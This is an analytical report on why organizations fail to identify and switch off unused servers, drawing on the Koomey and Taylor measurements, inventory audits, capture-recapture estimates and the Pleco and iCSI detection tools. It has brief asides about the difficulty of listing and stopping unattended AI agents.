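# Why organizations fail to find and switch off unused servers

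## What an unused server is and how many are left running

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. It may store an office's files, run a payroll database, deliver mail or answer requests to a website. Organizations keep their servers in data centers, which are rooms or whole buildings that supply power, cooling and network connections, and most servers stay on day and night. An unused server runs but does no work anyone needs. People in the trade also call it a comatose or zombie server. Unused servers take up electricity, floor space and software licenses. They are also a security risk, because staff seldom install the latest patches on a machine they have forgotten, and an intruder can get in through it.

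A server can be a physical machine or a virtual one. A virtual machine exists in software and has its own operating system, and its users can treat it as a separate computer, but it shares the processor and memory of a physical machine, called the host, with other virtual machines. Switching off an unused physical server saves all the electricity it drew, whereas deleting an unused virtual machine mostly frees room on the host, which stays on until someone has cleared it of virtual machines. Virtual machines are also easy to forget, because staff can create one in minutes without buying anything and there is no box in a rack for anyone to notice.

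Four groups usually have some say over a server, and each knows something different about it. The application team, which may be a group of developers or a business department, runs a program on the machine and knows what the program is for. IT operations staff patch the machine, back it up and respond when it fails. Building staff provide power and cooling. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cooling and power distribution took 31 percent of the electricity that US data centers used in 2024. Finance staff pay for hardware every few years or pay a cloud provider's bill every month.

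The savings from removing a server are scattered in much the same way. ENERGY STAR's *Identify and Remove Unused Servers*, a US government guidance page, cites an estimate that retiring one ordinary rack server saves $500 a year in energy, $500 in operating system licenses and $1,500 in hardware maintenance. The savings are substantial across a thousand machines, but the electricity may come out of the building budget and the maintenance contract out of IT's. The application team, often the only people who can confirm that nobody needs the machine, may see none of the savings.

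Organizations rarely set out to have unused servers. Typically a project finishes or management cancels it, the staff move on to other work, and the server stays on because shutting it down was nobody's job. A company may also move an application to the cloud, plan to keep the old server running for a few weeks in case it has to move back, and then never switch it off. ENERGY STAR lists such fallback servers, along with spares that staff keep running "just in case" demand spikes and virtual machines created for a single test. A merger can leave the new company with two systems that do the same job and with servers that the remaining IT staff don't know about. Other servers were never used because the organization bought more capacity than it turned out to need.

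Little draws attention to an unused server. Monitoring tools warn staff when a machine fails or slows down, and an unused server may do neither for years. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, similarly argues in *The Case of the Zombie Servers* that managers have no reason to think about a server in a closet unless it malfunctions. Even people who suspect that a machine is unused may not want to risk switching it off.

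### The measurements of 2014 and 2015

The consultancy McKinsey and the Uptime Institute, an industry advisory body, had each estimated that up to 30 percent of servers were comatose. Jonathan Koomey, a research fellow at Stanford, and Jon Taylor of the consultancy Anthesis then obtained machine-level data from TSO Logic, a company whose software queries servers over the network. *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'* (Koomey and Taylor, 2015) reported the first results, from nearly 4,000 physical servers in five data centers. Thirty percent of the machines had delivered no computing or information services over six months in 2014. The count included abandoned servers and servers that nobody would ever need, but excluded machines waiting for setup.

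Koomey and Taylor also multiplied their 30 percent by a 2012 count of 35 million servers worldwide to estimate that about 10 million were comatose. NRDC and others repeated that estimate, which was extrapolated from five sites.

The fuller study, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017), covers six months of 2015. It adds seven sites to four of the original five, for a total of more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines. TSO Logic's software recorded processor, memory and network activity and user connections every five minutes, then merged the readings into quarter-hour intervals and marked each interval active or inactive. Koomey and Taylor used those marks to sort the machines into three classes, with separate rules for hosts.

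| Class | Ordinary physical server or virtual machine | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Activity in at least 5 percent of the intervals | At least one of its virtual machines is active |
| Idle | Some activity, but in less than 5 percent of the intervals | A calculated number: the hosts left over if the firm packed its virtual machines as tightly as it could |
| Comatose | No activity in six months or more | No activity in six months or more, or no virtual machines on it at all |

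At the seven new sites, 23 percent of the physical servers were comatose. Koomey and Taylor wanted a figure for a typical company that had done nothing about the problem. By 2015 the older sites had been clearing out machines, so they combined those sites' 2014 data with the new sites' 2015 data, which gave 25 percent. Using 2015 data throughout gives about 20 percent. About 30 percent of the virtual machines and about 10 percent of the hosts were comatose. These figures suggest that virtualization moved much of the waste from physical servers to virtual machines, although many people in the industry had expected it to cure low utilization.

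The 25 percent figure is a rough estimate. It comes from only twelve sites, and Koomey and Taylor warn against drawing precise conclusions from so small a sample. All the data came from customers of one vendor, which sells a tool for finding comatose servers. It is unclear which way this biases the result, because a firm that buys the tool may manage its servers better than most, or may have bought it because it suspected that many were unused. Comatose servers are also not exactly the same group as unused ones. A standby machine can be inactive for six months and still be needed, while a server that only receives antivirus updates may show enough network traffic to be left out of the count.

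The study gives the number of quarter-hour intervals in the six months as 5,760, and counts a server as active if it was busy in 288 of them. But 5,760 quarter-hours is only 60 days, and six months contain about 17,500. This may just be an error in the write-up. If the software captured only 60 days, though, a server that runs only a quarterly report could have been classed as comatose, and the true share of unused servers would be lower than the published one.

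### Newer figures

No one appears to have repeated the measurement in 2025 or 2026, and where companies run their workloads has changed considerably since 2015. Uptime Institute (2026) found that, for the first time, outside providers' facilities and services held a larger share of IT workloads than companies' own data centers. Dubie (2026), in *Data center costs, staffing remain difficult, Uptime reports*, gives the shares as 46 and 44 percent. Koomey and Taylor's percentages describe companies' own data centers, which now hold the smaller share.

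Cloud providers publish large studies of how heavily their machines are used, but these don't show how many are unused. For *Coach* (2025), researchers traced over a million virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud for two weeks in May 2024, recording the highest use of processor, memory, network and storage in every five-minute interval. They call low utilization "ubiquitous" in cloud platforms. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025) covers 30 days on the cloud of SAP, a business-software company, where roughly 38 percent of virtual machines used less than 70 percent of the memory their users had requested. Some of those machines lasted minutes and others years. Neither study's data can distinguish a lightly loaded machine that somebody depends on from a forgotten one, because the provider sees only the load from outside and, to protect confidentiality, does not look into what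 its customers are running.

The closest thing to a current estimate is of electricity use. Capacity's *Data centres continue to guzzle electricity* (2026) reports that the International Data Center Authority, an industry body, found that as much as 13 percent of US data center consumption goes to unused cloud services and containers (packaged programs that share one operating system). The article puts the waste at more than three gigawatts. That is close to what other data imply. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average draw of about 22 gigawatts, and 13 percent of that is just under three. But Capacity does not explain how the Authority arrived at its percentage, and a share of electricity does not show how many servers are unused.

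The number of unused servers today is unknown. The old 25 percent figure is best read as evidence that the problem was large in ordinary company data centers a decade ago. There is no basis for applying that share to the 30.9 million servers that Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab estimate were in the United States in 2024, which would give nearly eight million unused ones. They derive their total from shipments and average lifetimes, so their model counts a forgotten server like any other until it reaches retirement age.

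### From 34 percent to 8 in a year

The most interesting result in the 2017 study concerns what happened at the older sites. The firms in the first sample learned from TSO Logic's tools how many of their servers were comatose, and a year later Koomey and Taylor looked again. One of the five sites did not release its data for the second year. At the other four, the comatose share of physical servers had fallen from 34 percent to 8. (A summary that Koomey, in *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*, quotes has the fall as 30 to 8. The 30 belongs to all five sites, so 34 is the fair starting point.)

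The published figures allow a rough count of the machines. The site that dropped out had about 1,000 servers, which leaves about 3,000 at the other four, and 34 percent of those, or about 1,000, were comatose. The study's other percentages imply that the four sites still had only a little over 3,000 servers a year later, of which 8 percent, or about 250, were comatose. So the firms got rid of about 750 comatose machines or gave them work. Growth cannot explain the drop, because the four sites would have needed more than 12,000 machines for 1,000 comatose servers to make up only 8 percent. The missing site cannot explain it either. By the same arithmetic, about a fifth of its servers were comatose in 2014, and even if it removed none of them, the share across all five sites would still have dropped from 30 percent to about 11 percent.

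Koomey and Taylor attribute the fall to firms seeing the evidence. That seems likely, but they had no comparison group of firms that never saw the numbers, and some of the four may have been replacing old hardware that year anyway. Firms that install discovery software are presumably also more willing than most to act on what it finds. Still, ENERGY STAR reports a large clear-out at the bank Barclays, which removed 5,515 obsolete servers in 2012, cutting its power draw by around three megawatts and its energy costs by $3.4 million a year.

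Ignorance is surely part of the reason more organizations don't get rid of most of their unused servers, which can be done within a year. In a 2010 survey by the Green Grid, an industry group, a third of IT managers had not yet tried to identify their unused servers. But two findings suggest that a measuring tool alone would not solve the problem. A year after the four sites had seen the evidence, 8 percent of their servers were still comatose, nearly a quarter of the share they started with. The sample in which 30 percent of virtual machines were comatose also included those four sites, although the study does not give their virtual machines separately. In their first study, Koomey and Taylor had already concluded that the changes companies need are "not primarily technical" and have to do with management practices, information flows and incentives.

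Getting rid of an unused server takes several steps, and each depends on the one before. Someone has to list the machines that exist and work out which do nothing useful. For each of those, someone has to find the owner, meaning the person or team with the authority and the duty to say whether anyone still needs it. Someone then has to decide whether to switch it off, often without a clear answer from the owner. Staff first switch the server off in a way they can reverse. If nothing breaks, they wipe the data, reclaim the licenses and network addresses, and remove the machine. The trade calls everything from the switching off onward decommissioning. The organization also has to change how it hands out servers, or new unused ones will replace the old. Anyone trying to stop an AI agent (software in which an AI model takes actions over many steps, using tools and accounts, with little supervision)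 after the people who started it had left would face much the same steps. A server stays on unless somebody acts, so a failure at any step before the switching off is enough to keep it running.

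## Listing the machines and why the records are wrong

An inventory is any list of an organization's machines. In a small organization it may be a spreadsheet with one row per machine, listing its name, location, purpose and owner. Larger organizations usually keep a configuration management database, or CMDB, which also records how machines, applications and services depend on one another. The entry for a database server might link it to the payroll application that reads from it, the host it runs on and the storage that holds its files. Someone considering switching off the server can use those links to judge what would break.

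*Ask not what your CMDB can do for you*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes how organizations should divide the work of keeping a CMDB up to date. Each application and piece of infrastructure has an owner who keeps its entry correct, while a central team runs the database and checks data quality. Discovery tools, which search the network for machines, fill in many of the technical details. Other updates should come through change tickets, which are requests that someone must approve before staff alter or shut down a system. AWS writes that in practice most CMDB efforts fail because nobody updates, verifies or retires the entries. An engineer who has just shut down a server has little to gain from correcting the database.

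An inventory can omit machines that are running, or list machines that have since changed or no longer exist. Missing entries do more harm to a search for unused servers, because people working through the inventory will never ask whether an unlisted machine is still needed. Outdated entries mostly waste time. Staff look for servers that were removed years ago, and after enough of these searches they stop trusting the list.

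The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax agency, the IRS, found both errors in one inventory. For *The IRS Made Some Progress Implementing Effective Protection for the Platform* (2025), auditors compared the inventory of one group of IRS servers with security scans. The scans had found production machines that were missing from the inventory, and the inventory listed some machines as "in use" after the IRS had retired them or put them in storage. TIGTA blacked out the counts, so the size of the problem is not public. IRS managers blamed a recent move to a new inventory system, and by February 2025 they had corrected the misclassified entries.

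### How records go out of date

Small omissions add up quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 percent of an organization's machines change each month and staff record half of the changes. Then 1 percent of the correct entries become wrong each month, and after three years about 30 percent of all entries are wrong (1 − 0.99^36 ≈ 0.30). If staff record 80 percent of the changes, only 0.4 percent of the correct entries become wrong each month, and about 13 percent of all entries are wrong after three years.

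This calculation assumes that nobody ever repairs a wrong entry. If each recorded change also corrects any earlier mistakes about that machine, the two results fall to about 26 and 10 percent. But such repairs help unused servers least, because hardly anyone makes changes to them. A server can also become unused without any change to the machine. When a project ends, its server keeps the same name, address and operating system, so nobody needs to file a change ticket. The entry can be technically correct and still list a purpose that has lapsed and an owner who has left.

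Records also pick up many errors at once when they pass from one system or company to another. The US National Archives (NARA) lost track of much of its equipment this way. According to its inspector general's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026), a contractor whose work ended in 2022 did not hand over a complete or accurate copy of the equipment records, and the Archives had no timely process for checking what it received. The inspector general later examined more than 25,000 records. Over 2,500 had no asset tag, the unique identifier for a physical device, and 78 percent named no assigned user.

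The 78 percent probably overstates the problem, since the list covers laptops and phones as well as servers, and a spare laptop has no user. The missing tags are more serious because they make it hard to match a record to a device. The Archives has since carried out physical inventories, surveyed its staff and collected tag numbers while replacing equipment, but the records are still incomplete. It has also acquired its own copy of the tracking software, so future contractors will not need to bring theirs.

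Mergers cause similar trouble. *SoK*, a 2021 review by Vermeer, West and colleagues of methods for finding an organization's systems, points out that an acquired company's network addresses may stay registered under its old name. A search for the new owner's name then misses them.

### Sun Life's audit

When the insurer Sun Life Financial took back the management of its data centers from an outsourcing provider in 2011, it found that 40 percent of its servers were doing nothing (Heslin, 2014, *Decommissioning as a Discipline*). Rocco Alonzi, who was responsible for the company's data center governance, arranged a three-month audit in which people walked the floor and compared the machines in the racks with the company's asset database. Alonzi says in one account that a couple of university students did this work, and in another that a contractor did.

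The walkers found servers in the racks that were not in the database. Alonzi's team also asked the groups that supported servers, storage and networks which hardware each of their services used. Many machines were still unexplained, and Alonzi recalls having to "drag people onto the raised floor", point to a cabinet and ask what the servers in it did. The two exercises led Sun Life to switch off about 400 servers.

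Alonzi put the accuracy of the data at about 80 percent, but it is not clear which data that figure describes. The remark follows a description of matching the walkers' findings to applications, so it may refer to the information they collected rather than to the original database. Heslin also doesn't give Sun Life's total number of servers, so we can't tell whether the 400 included all of the idle 40 percent.

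Sun Life reported removing 387 servers in 2012, which saved 32 kilowatts and $8,800 a month. That is about $270 per server a year, far below the $2,500 estimate that ENERGY STAR cites. Even so, the total is more than $100,000 a year, which was probably enough to pay for the three-month walk-through.

### Surveys and independent audits

Most published figures on CMDB accuracy come from companies that sell tools for improving it. In a YouGov survey for Oomnitza, which sells asset management software, 56 percent of companies put the accuracy of their CMDB at 85 percent or less, according to BetaNews' *Nearly half of enterprises face increased cost*. BetaNews' *Poor data quality is hindering AI adoption* reports that in a survey by Device42, which sells discovery tools, only 17 percent of respondents said their CMDB was fully accurate and in regular use, and 58 percent lacked confidence in their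 view of their own infrastructure.

These answers are opinions. A company that has never compared its CMDB with anything else cannot know how accurate it is, and respondents may mean different things by accuracy. One might count an entry with the right address and the wrong owner as correct, while another might not.

Vendors' figures aren't always consistent either. Oomnitza states on its website, without giving a source, that the average CMDB is about 40 to 70 percent accurate. But if 56 percent of companies have CMDBs that are at most 85 percent accurate, the other 44 percent have CMDBs above that level. The overall average could then be as low as 40 percent only if the first group averaged less than 5 percent.

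Public auditors have less reason to exaggerate, and some check records against machines. The most useful recent audit is *Cybersecurity of IT Servers* (2025), by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) in Australia. It covers ten government departments and the state's IT provider, and none of the eleven had a complete and accurate server inventory. Eight had duplicate records, from 4 at one agency to more than 1,000 at another. The operating system was unknown for 11 percent of all server entries.

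Four of the agencies told VAGO that their discovery tools covered their entire server environment. VAGO checked the settings and found that all four were wrong. This mistake is easy to make because a discovery tool searches only the networks that staff have configured it to search. If they forget a network, the tool misses every machine on it and reports no error. An organization that buys a tool therefore still needs a good list of its networks.

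Other audits point the same way, although they are less specific about servers:

- The US Justice Department does not routinely check that its inventory of information systems is complete, according to its inspector general, DOJ OIG (2026). The last full certification was in March 2023, after a cybersecurity breach at the US Marshals Service. The auditors considered most of the record-keeping faults they found minor.
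- Clark County's *Information Technology CIS 1 Audit Report*, from Nevada, found that the county had a discovery tool but no single complete list of its equipment.
- TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to More … the Virtual Host Infrastructure Platform* (2021), with part of its title blacked out, found IRS host servers that the inventory recorded incorrectly. The IRS classified some others as "administratively lost". A lost host is worse than a lost ordinary server, because it may be carrying many virtual machines.

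Equipment records are not always poor. For the Auditor-General of South Australia's *ICT asset management* (2024), auditors scanned a sample of equipment on several agencies' networks and found some areas for improvement but no major concerns. Vermeer and colleagues say that any central inventory "necessarily" contains errors and omissions, but they offer this as background to their review and do not measure it.

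None of these audits gives an overall error rate for server inventories. The closest figure comes from an older check by the IRS, which tried in fiscal 2017 to verify every computer, server and smartphone on its books. TIGTA reports that the IRS verified 226,947 of 250,520 items, or 90.6 percent, against a target of at least 95 percent. A second search found only 23 percent of the items that staff had failed to verify the first time.

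The rest were not necessarily gone. In a more recent case, the IRS listed 1,308 devices from departed employees as unreturned and later located 714 of them, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The 90.6 percent figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole inventory, because staff who start from the list and look for each item can find entries whose machines are missing, but need a second source to search systematically for machines that aren't on the list.

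### What each source misses

An organization usually has several records that it can compare with its inventory, and each has different gaps.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network scan | Machines that answer a probe | Machines behind firewalls, machines that are off or disconnected at the time, and networks outside the scan |
| Traffic monitoring | Machines that communicate, including some behind firewalls | Silent machines, and traffic that does not pass the monitoring point |
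| Power readings | Physical machines that draw electricity, even if they are silent | Individual virtual machines, cloud services, and equipment without its own meter |
| Purchase records | Physical machines that the organization bought | Virtual machines, equipment from a merger, and whether a purchased machine still exists |
| Cloud bills | Machines that cost money in known accounts | Accounts that IT and finance do not know about, and everything in the organization's own buildings |
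| Floor walk | Physical machines in the rooms people visit | Virtual machines, cloud services, and servers in places nobody thinks to look |

For virtual machines, the best source is usually the software that manages the hosts, because it can list every virtual machine on them. That list is complete only if staff know about all the hosts. An AI agent may be even harder to list, since it can run under an existing account on a machine that is already in every record.

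Bartlett, Heidemann and Papadopoulos (2007), in *Understanding Passive and Active Service Discovery*, measured how much the first two sources in the table differ. They scanned the University of Southern California's network for machines offering any of five common services, such as web pages and databases, and also monitored traffic crossing the campus boundary. One scan found 1,707 servers. Twelve hours of monitoring found 327, of which 286 were also in the scan. Together the two methods found 1,748 servers, of which the scan found 98 percent and the monitoring 19 percent.

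Traffic monitoring is a poor way to find unused servers because they may have no traffic to monitor. It found more over time, eventually detecting between 72 and 91 percent of the servers on campus, partly because outsiders, some of them possibly attackers, were scanning the network. Idle servers responded to these scans, and the monitor recorded the responses.

Paper records also have gaps. Accounting Today's *TIGTA* reports that when auditors asked the IRS for the contracts behind its cloud services, the procurement office searched for two months and then stopped for lack of resources. The office that moves projects to the cloud had none of the contracts, and a third office produced contracts for another 32 applications. An organization that lists its services from its contracts can evidently miss some that it uses.

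Auditors have long recommended such comparisons. In 2008 TIGTA advised the IRS to scan for web servers every year and compare the results with its official register. It had found 1,811 unauthorized web servers on the network, according to Softpedia's *Security audit reveals impressive number of vulnerable or unauthorized web servers* (2008). In Victoria in 2025, only three of the eleven agencies reconciled their server records across all their environments.

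### Estimating the machines on neither list

Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of the total number of machines, including those on neither list. The method comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If the first list has M machines, the second has C, and R appear on both, the estimated total is M × C / R.

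Suppose a scan finds 820 physical servers, a floor walk finds 700, and 630 are on both lists. The scan found 630 of the 700 servers from the floor walk, or 90 percent. If it also found 90 percent of all the servers, there are 820 / 0.9, or about 911. The lists contain 820 + 700 − 630 = 890 different servers, so about 21 are on neither list.

Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*, applied a more elaborate version of capture-recapture to the whole internet. Probing found 524 million addresses in use, and adding other sources, such as server logs, raised the count to 714 million. They estimated the true number was at least 950 million to 1,090 million, so probing had found about half.

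The simple formula depends on four assumptions, which *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out while estimating deaths in Gaza. For servers, these are that no machines are added or removed between the two counts, that every machine has the same chance of being found, that appearing on one list does not affect the chance of appearing on the other, and that staff match the entries on the two lists correctly.

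Forgotten servers violate the second assumption, which makes the two lists look related even if the scan and the walk are independent. Both are likely to miss a server in a locked closet at a branch office, on an old network that nobody scans. The machines the walkers do find are mostly well-known ones that the scan also finds easily. The overlap is therefore too large, which makes the scan appear more complete than it is and the estimate too low.

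The error can be large. Suppose the organization actually has 1,000 physical servers, of which 800 are well known and 200 forgotten. The scan finds 96 percent of the well-known servers and 26 percent of the forgotten ones, while the walk finds 80 percent and 30 percent, and the two searches are independent within each group. The scan then finds 768 + 52 = 820 servers, the walk finds 640 + 60 = 700, and about 614 + 16 = 630 are on both lists. These counts are the same as in the first example, so the formula again gives 911. But 110 servers are on neither list, rather than the 21 the formula implies, and about 104 of the 110 are forgotten ones. The organization cannot tell from the three counts which of the two cases it is in.

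Matching mistakes, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If a floor walker writes down serial numbers and a scan records network addresses, staff may not realize that two entries describe the same machine. If they missed 30 of the 630 matches, the estimate would rise from 911 to about 957. Servers that are added or removed during a three-month walk have a similar effect, because they can appear on one list and not the other.

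For Bartlett and colleagues' campus data, the formula gives about 1,950 servers, some 200 more than the two methods found. That total would lower the scan's coverage from 98 percent to about 87 percent. But firewalls may have blocked the scan from reaching some of the servers that only the traffic monitor found, which would make the estimate too high. It is hard to say which error is larger.

A third list lets a statistician estimate how strongly the first two are related, but it does not solve the problem. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested a three-list version on the logs of AI agents, where the true number of actions was known. A 95 percent interval should contain the true number 95 percent of the time, and it did so about that often when records went missing independently and the matching was exact. Theodoro then increased losses by a fifth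 among the actions that one of the three logs could not see. The interval now contained the true number only 19 percent of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so its width gave readers little reason to doubt the result.

An organization that gets 911 from its own lists should therefore treat that as a rough minimum, if it matched the entries carefully and took both counts at about the same time. The disagreements between the lists are more useful than the total. In the example, the scan found 190 servers that the walkers missed, which may be in rooms they never entered. The walkers found 70 that the scan missed, and staff can go and look at all of them. Some may be busy servers behind a firewall, but others may be servers that someone disconnected from the network years ago and left running.

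## Telling unused machines from used ones

Once staff have a reasonably complete list of machines, they have to work out which ones nobody needs. They usually measure activity, such as processor load or network traffic, because software can record it without anyone having to find out what each machine is for. But activity is an unreliable measure of need, because an essential machine can be almost idle and a machine that nobody needs can be busy every night.

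A company might keep a copy of its payroll system in another city in case a fire destroys the main one. This disaster-recovery server may do no payroll work for years, but the company still needs it. Other machines are quiet because their work is light, such as a server on which a programmer edits text. Still others are needed only occasionally, such as a server that stores important key files or runs a quarterly job.

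Unused machines are often still busy. Large organizations install programs on every server to scan for viruses, make backups and apply updates, and these keep running after the server's real work has ended. Shen, Young and colleagues (2016) point out in *Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection* that these programs can use a lot of capacity and start at random times, which makes them harder to filter out.

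Low activity is also too common to identify unused machines. In *A Supervised Learning Model for Identifying Inactive VMs* (2016), Kim, Zeng and colleagues measured 200 virtual machines in a company data center over five working days. Eighty percent used less than 10 percent of their processor capacity and less than 20 percent of their memory, so a rule that flagged every machine below those levels would have flagged most of them. The researchers also examined individual machines and found that many of the low-activity ones could not be assumed to be unused.

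Many firms have used cruder methods. In a survey reported in *Unused Servers Cost Businesses $25B Annually* (Burt, 2009), 63 percent of IT managers said they found unused servers by manual checks, by trial and error, or by waiting until a system broke down. Seventy-two percent relied on processor use to judge their servers' efficiency. Kelton Research ran the survey for the Alliance to Save Energy and 1E, which sells automation software and so benefits if firms think their methods are poor. The 63 percent figure also combines three methods, and a careful manual check may be quite reliable.

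### Power, processor and network readings

*Guidance on Identifying Zombie Servers in Data Centers* (Herrlin, 2024), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, recommends checking the inventory, then each machine's power draw over time, and then its processor use. The inventory comes first because the same reading can mean different things on physical and virtual servers, or on machines with different purposes.

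Power is the easiest of these to measure, because many racks have power strips that meter each outlet and modern servers have built-in sensors. The pattern of a server's power draw over time is more useful than the level alone. A working server's draw tends to rise and fall with demand, whereas an unused physical server's draw is often flat. The level alone isn't very informative, because a server draws a good deal of power even when it does nothing. Herrlin puts the idle draw of modern servers at around 10 to 30 percent of full power, and the draw of a typical server working at a tenth of its capacity at 35 percent.

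Herrlin treats a flat line as a good sign that a physical server is unused. However, a physical standby server could produce the same line, and an unused server that runs a backup every night would not produce a flat one.

For virtual machines, staff need processor readings instead. Herrlin recommends checking which programs use the processor as well as how busy it is. If a virus scanner and an update service account for nearly all the work, the machine may be unused even if it looks busy. Network monitoring can pick out machines that neither send nor receive data, but a machine with some traffic may still be unused, since idle servers may answer outsiders' scans, as they did on Bartlett and colleagues' campus.

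Virtual machines add a further complication because the software that distributes work among them may keep some idle in case demand suddenly rises. If staff delete one of these, the software may later look for a machine that no longer exists. Herrlin therefore advises watching a virtual machine for an extended period and finding out why the software has not used it.

The guidance gives no error rates for these checks. Researchers at IBM and two universities built two tools, Pleco and iCSI, and compared the tools' results with what the machines' owners said.

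### Tracing dependencies from the users

Pleco, the tool that Shen and colleagues built, looks for machines that nobody depends on, either directly or through another machine. The idea comes from garbage collection in programming, which frees any memory that no active part of a program refers to. Pleco works in five steps.

1. A small program on each machine collects logins, network connections, log files and application settings.
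2. Pleco turns these into a graph, in which a link runs from each user of a machine to the machine it uses. A special point called the root stands for all human users and any outside systems.
3. Each link gets a level from 0 (inactive) to 3 (almost certainly active). A connection that a user made yesterday gets a high level, and one that has been idle for over a week gets a lower one.
4. Pleco removes the level 0 links and flags every machine that it can no longer reach from the root as unused with high confidence. It then removes the level 1 links, which gives the medium-confidence flags, and the level 2 links, which gives the low-confidence ones. Any machine it can still reach is in use.
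5. A decision tree, a model that sorts machines by a series of tests on their processor, network and disk activity, checks the flags. If it is more than 80 percent sure that a flagged machine is unused, the confidence goes up a level. If it is more than 80 percent sure that the machine is active, the confidence goes down a level.

An invented example with four machines shows how this works.

| Machine | Link leading to it | Result from the graph | Activity | Final result |
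|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll web server | Staff used it yesterday (3) | In use | Not considered | In use |
| Payroll database | The web server's settings point to it (3) | In use | Not considered | In use |
| Test server | A connection idle for over a week (1) | Unused, medium confidence | Quiet | Unused, high confidence |
| Old report server | A login two years ago (0) | Unused, high confidence | Busy every night | Unused, medium confidence |

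Nobody logs in to the database, but Pleco can reach it through the web server. The old report server copies data from the same database every night, but that link runs from the report server to the database, so it isn't evidence that anyone needs the report server. Here the activity check makes the result slightly worse because it lowers the confidence of a correct flag. The check is meant to catch dependencies that Pleco has missed, which can happen because Pleco needs a separate module for each type of application.

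Shen and colleagues tested Pleco on 51 virtual machines with eight owners in an IBM research cloud. By the final count, 18 of the machines were unused. Pleco flagged seven machines with high confidence, six of which were unused, and 18 with medium confidence, 12 of which were unused. It correctly classed the other 26 as in use. So it found all 18 unused machines but also flagged seven that were in use.

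The high-confidence flags were more reliable, but they covered only a third of the unused machines. There were only seven of these flags, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly 100 percent.

The researchers also tried the decision tree by itself. When it flagged a machine as unused, it was usually right, but it missed many unused machines because background programs kept them busy. It would probably do worse in an ordinary company's cloud, since the research cloud had fewer background programs and no disaster-recovery servers.

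### When the owners are wrong

The Pleco test used the owners' answers to check the tool, but some of those answers were wrong at first. The owners initially recognized only 10 of their 18 unused machines, calling the other eight productive, and they called one productive machine unused. They corrected themselves over several rounds, in which Pleco showed them what was running on each machine and what depended on it.

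Forgetting was at least part of the reason, since Shen and colleagues found that the display helped remind owners what their machines were doing. Owners may also lean toward "in use" because that answer is safer for them. They could lose work by giving up a machine they still need, but may never see the bill for keeping one they don't.

Of Pleco's 25 flags, 18 (72 percent) were correct according to the final answers. If the owners' first answers had been used instead, these mistakes would have reduced that number to 10 or 11 (40 to 44 percent).

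The owners' final answers aren't fully independent of Pleco either. Pleco had flagged all eight machines that owners moved from productive to unproductive, and the owners had been looking at its evidence when they changed their minds. Most of the corrections were probably right, because the owners had learned something new about their machines. But some owners may have deferred to the tool, which would make it look more accurate than it was.

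### Sorting machines by purpose

Kim and colleagues began with 70 virtual machines whose owners had said whether the machines were in use. They tested 27 measures, such as processor load and login frequency, and found that none had a correlation above 0.5 with the owners' answers (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The owners explained that the signs of use depend on the kind of machine. A machine for data analysis uses its processor heavily, while a programmer's machine may do little computing but have someone logged in all day.

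When the researchers sorted the machines by purpose, they found strong correlations with use. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of network connections on analysis machines and 0.91 for daytime login hours on development machines. These values are rough because the 70 machines were split into five groups, an average of 14 per group, but the improvement from sorting is large.

They built this finding into a tool, which Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2017) describe in *iCSI*. It starts with four rules and flags a machine immediately if all four are true:

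- The machine has not rebooted in the last six months.
- Nobody has logged in during the last three months.
- No significant program is running, meaning none from a list of 25 classes such as databases and web servers.
- The machine has had no connections with outside machines or applications during the measurement period.

In the sample of 70, these rules identified only 5 to 7 percent of the unused machines. They miss an unused machine if it has rebooted automatically even once or is still running a database.

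For the remaining machines, iCSI infers the purpose from the programs that are running. A database suggests storage, for instance, but it could also be part of a programmer's test setup, so a machine can have several purposes with different weights. For each purpose, a linear support vector machine, which learns a dividing line between used and unused machines from labeled examples, looks at the measures that matter for that purpose and gives a 1 for "in use" or a 0 for "unused". The final score is the weighted average:

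score = (w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w is the weight of a purpose, and ψ is 1 if the machine looks in use for that purpose and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a machine has a weight of 0.7 for development and 0.3 for storage, and looks in use for development but not for storage. Its score is 0.7. iCSI flags machines that score 0.5 or less.

Finally, iCSI checks the network and removes the flag from any machine that depends on one it has classed as in use. This helps with clusters, where activity is easy to recognize on the controlling machine but not on the machines under it. It might also remove the flag from the old report server in the Pleco example, which connects to the payroll database every night.

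The researchers ran iCSI on 750 virtual machines for four weeks, taking readings every four hours, and asked the roughly 200 owners which machines were in use. In this study, a "positive" is a machine in use rather than an unused one. The reported recall of 0.90 therefore means that iCSI recognized 90 percent of the machines in use, and the precision of 0.81 means that 81 percent of the machines it classed as in use really were.

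Someone deciding what to switch off needs to know what share of flagged machines are in use. iCSI wrongly flagged 47 machines as unused, down from 69 before the network check. Calculating the share also requires the total number of flags, which the study doesn't make clear. It reports 472 active and 278 inactive machines, but these could be either the true numbers or iCSI's classification.

- If 472 machines were truly in use, iCSI recognized 425 of them. A precision of 0.81 then implies that it classed about 525 machines as in use and flagged the other 225. So 47 of 225 flags were wrong, or 21 percent.
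- If iCSI flagged 278 machines, 47 of 278 flags were wrong, or 17 percent.

The 21 percent figure is more likely to be correct, because 425 out of 472 matches the published recall and the researchers elsewhere treat the 472 as machines that users identified as active. If so, iCSI also missed about 100 of the 278 unused machines.

Pleco did much worse on these 750 machines than on the 51 in its own test. It flagged 115 machines that were in use, which the same arithmetic suggests was about half of its flags, compared with 7 of 25 before. Kim and colleagues blame its reliance on links between machines, since 142 of the 472 active machines had no outside connections. iCSI has not had a similar test on machines from elsewhere, because all 750 belonged to the IBM research division where the team had developed it.

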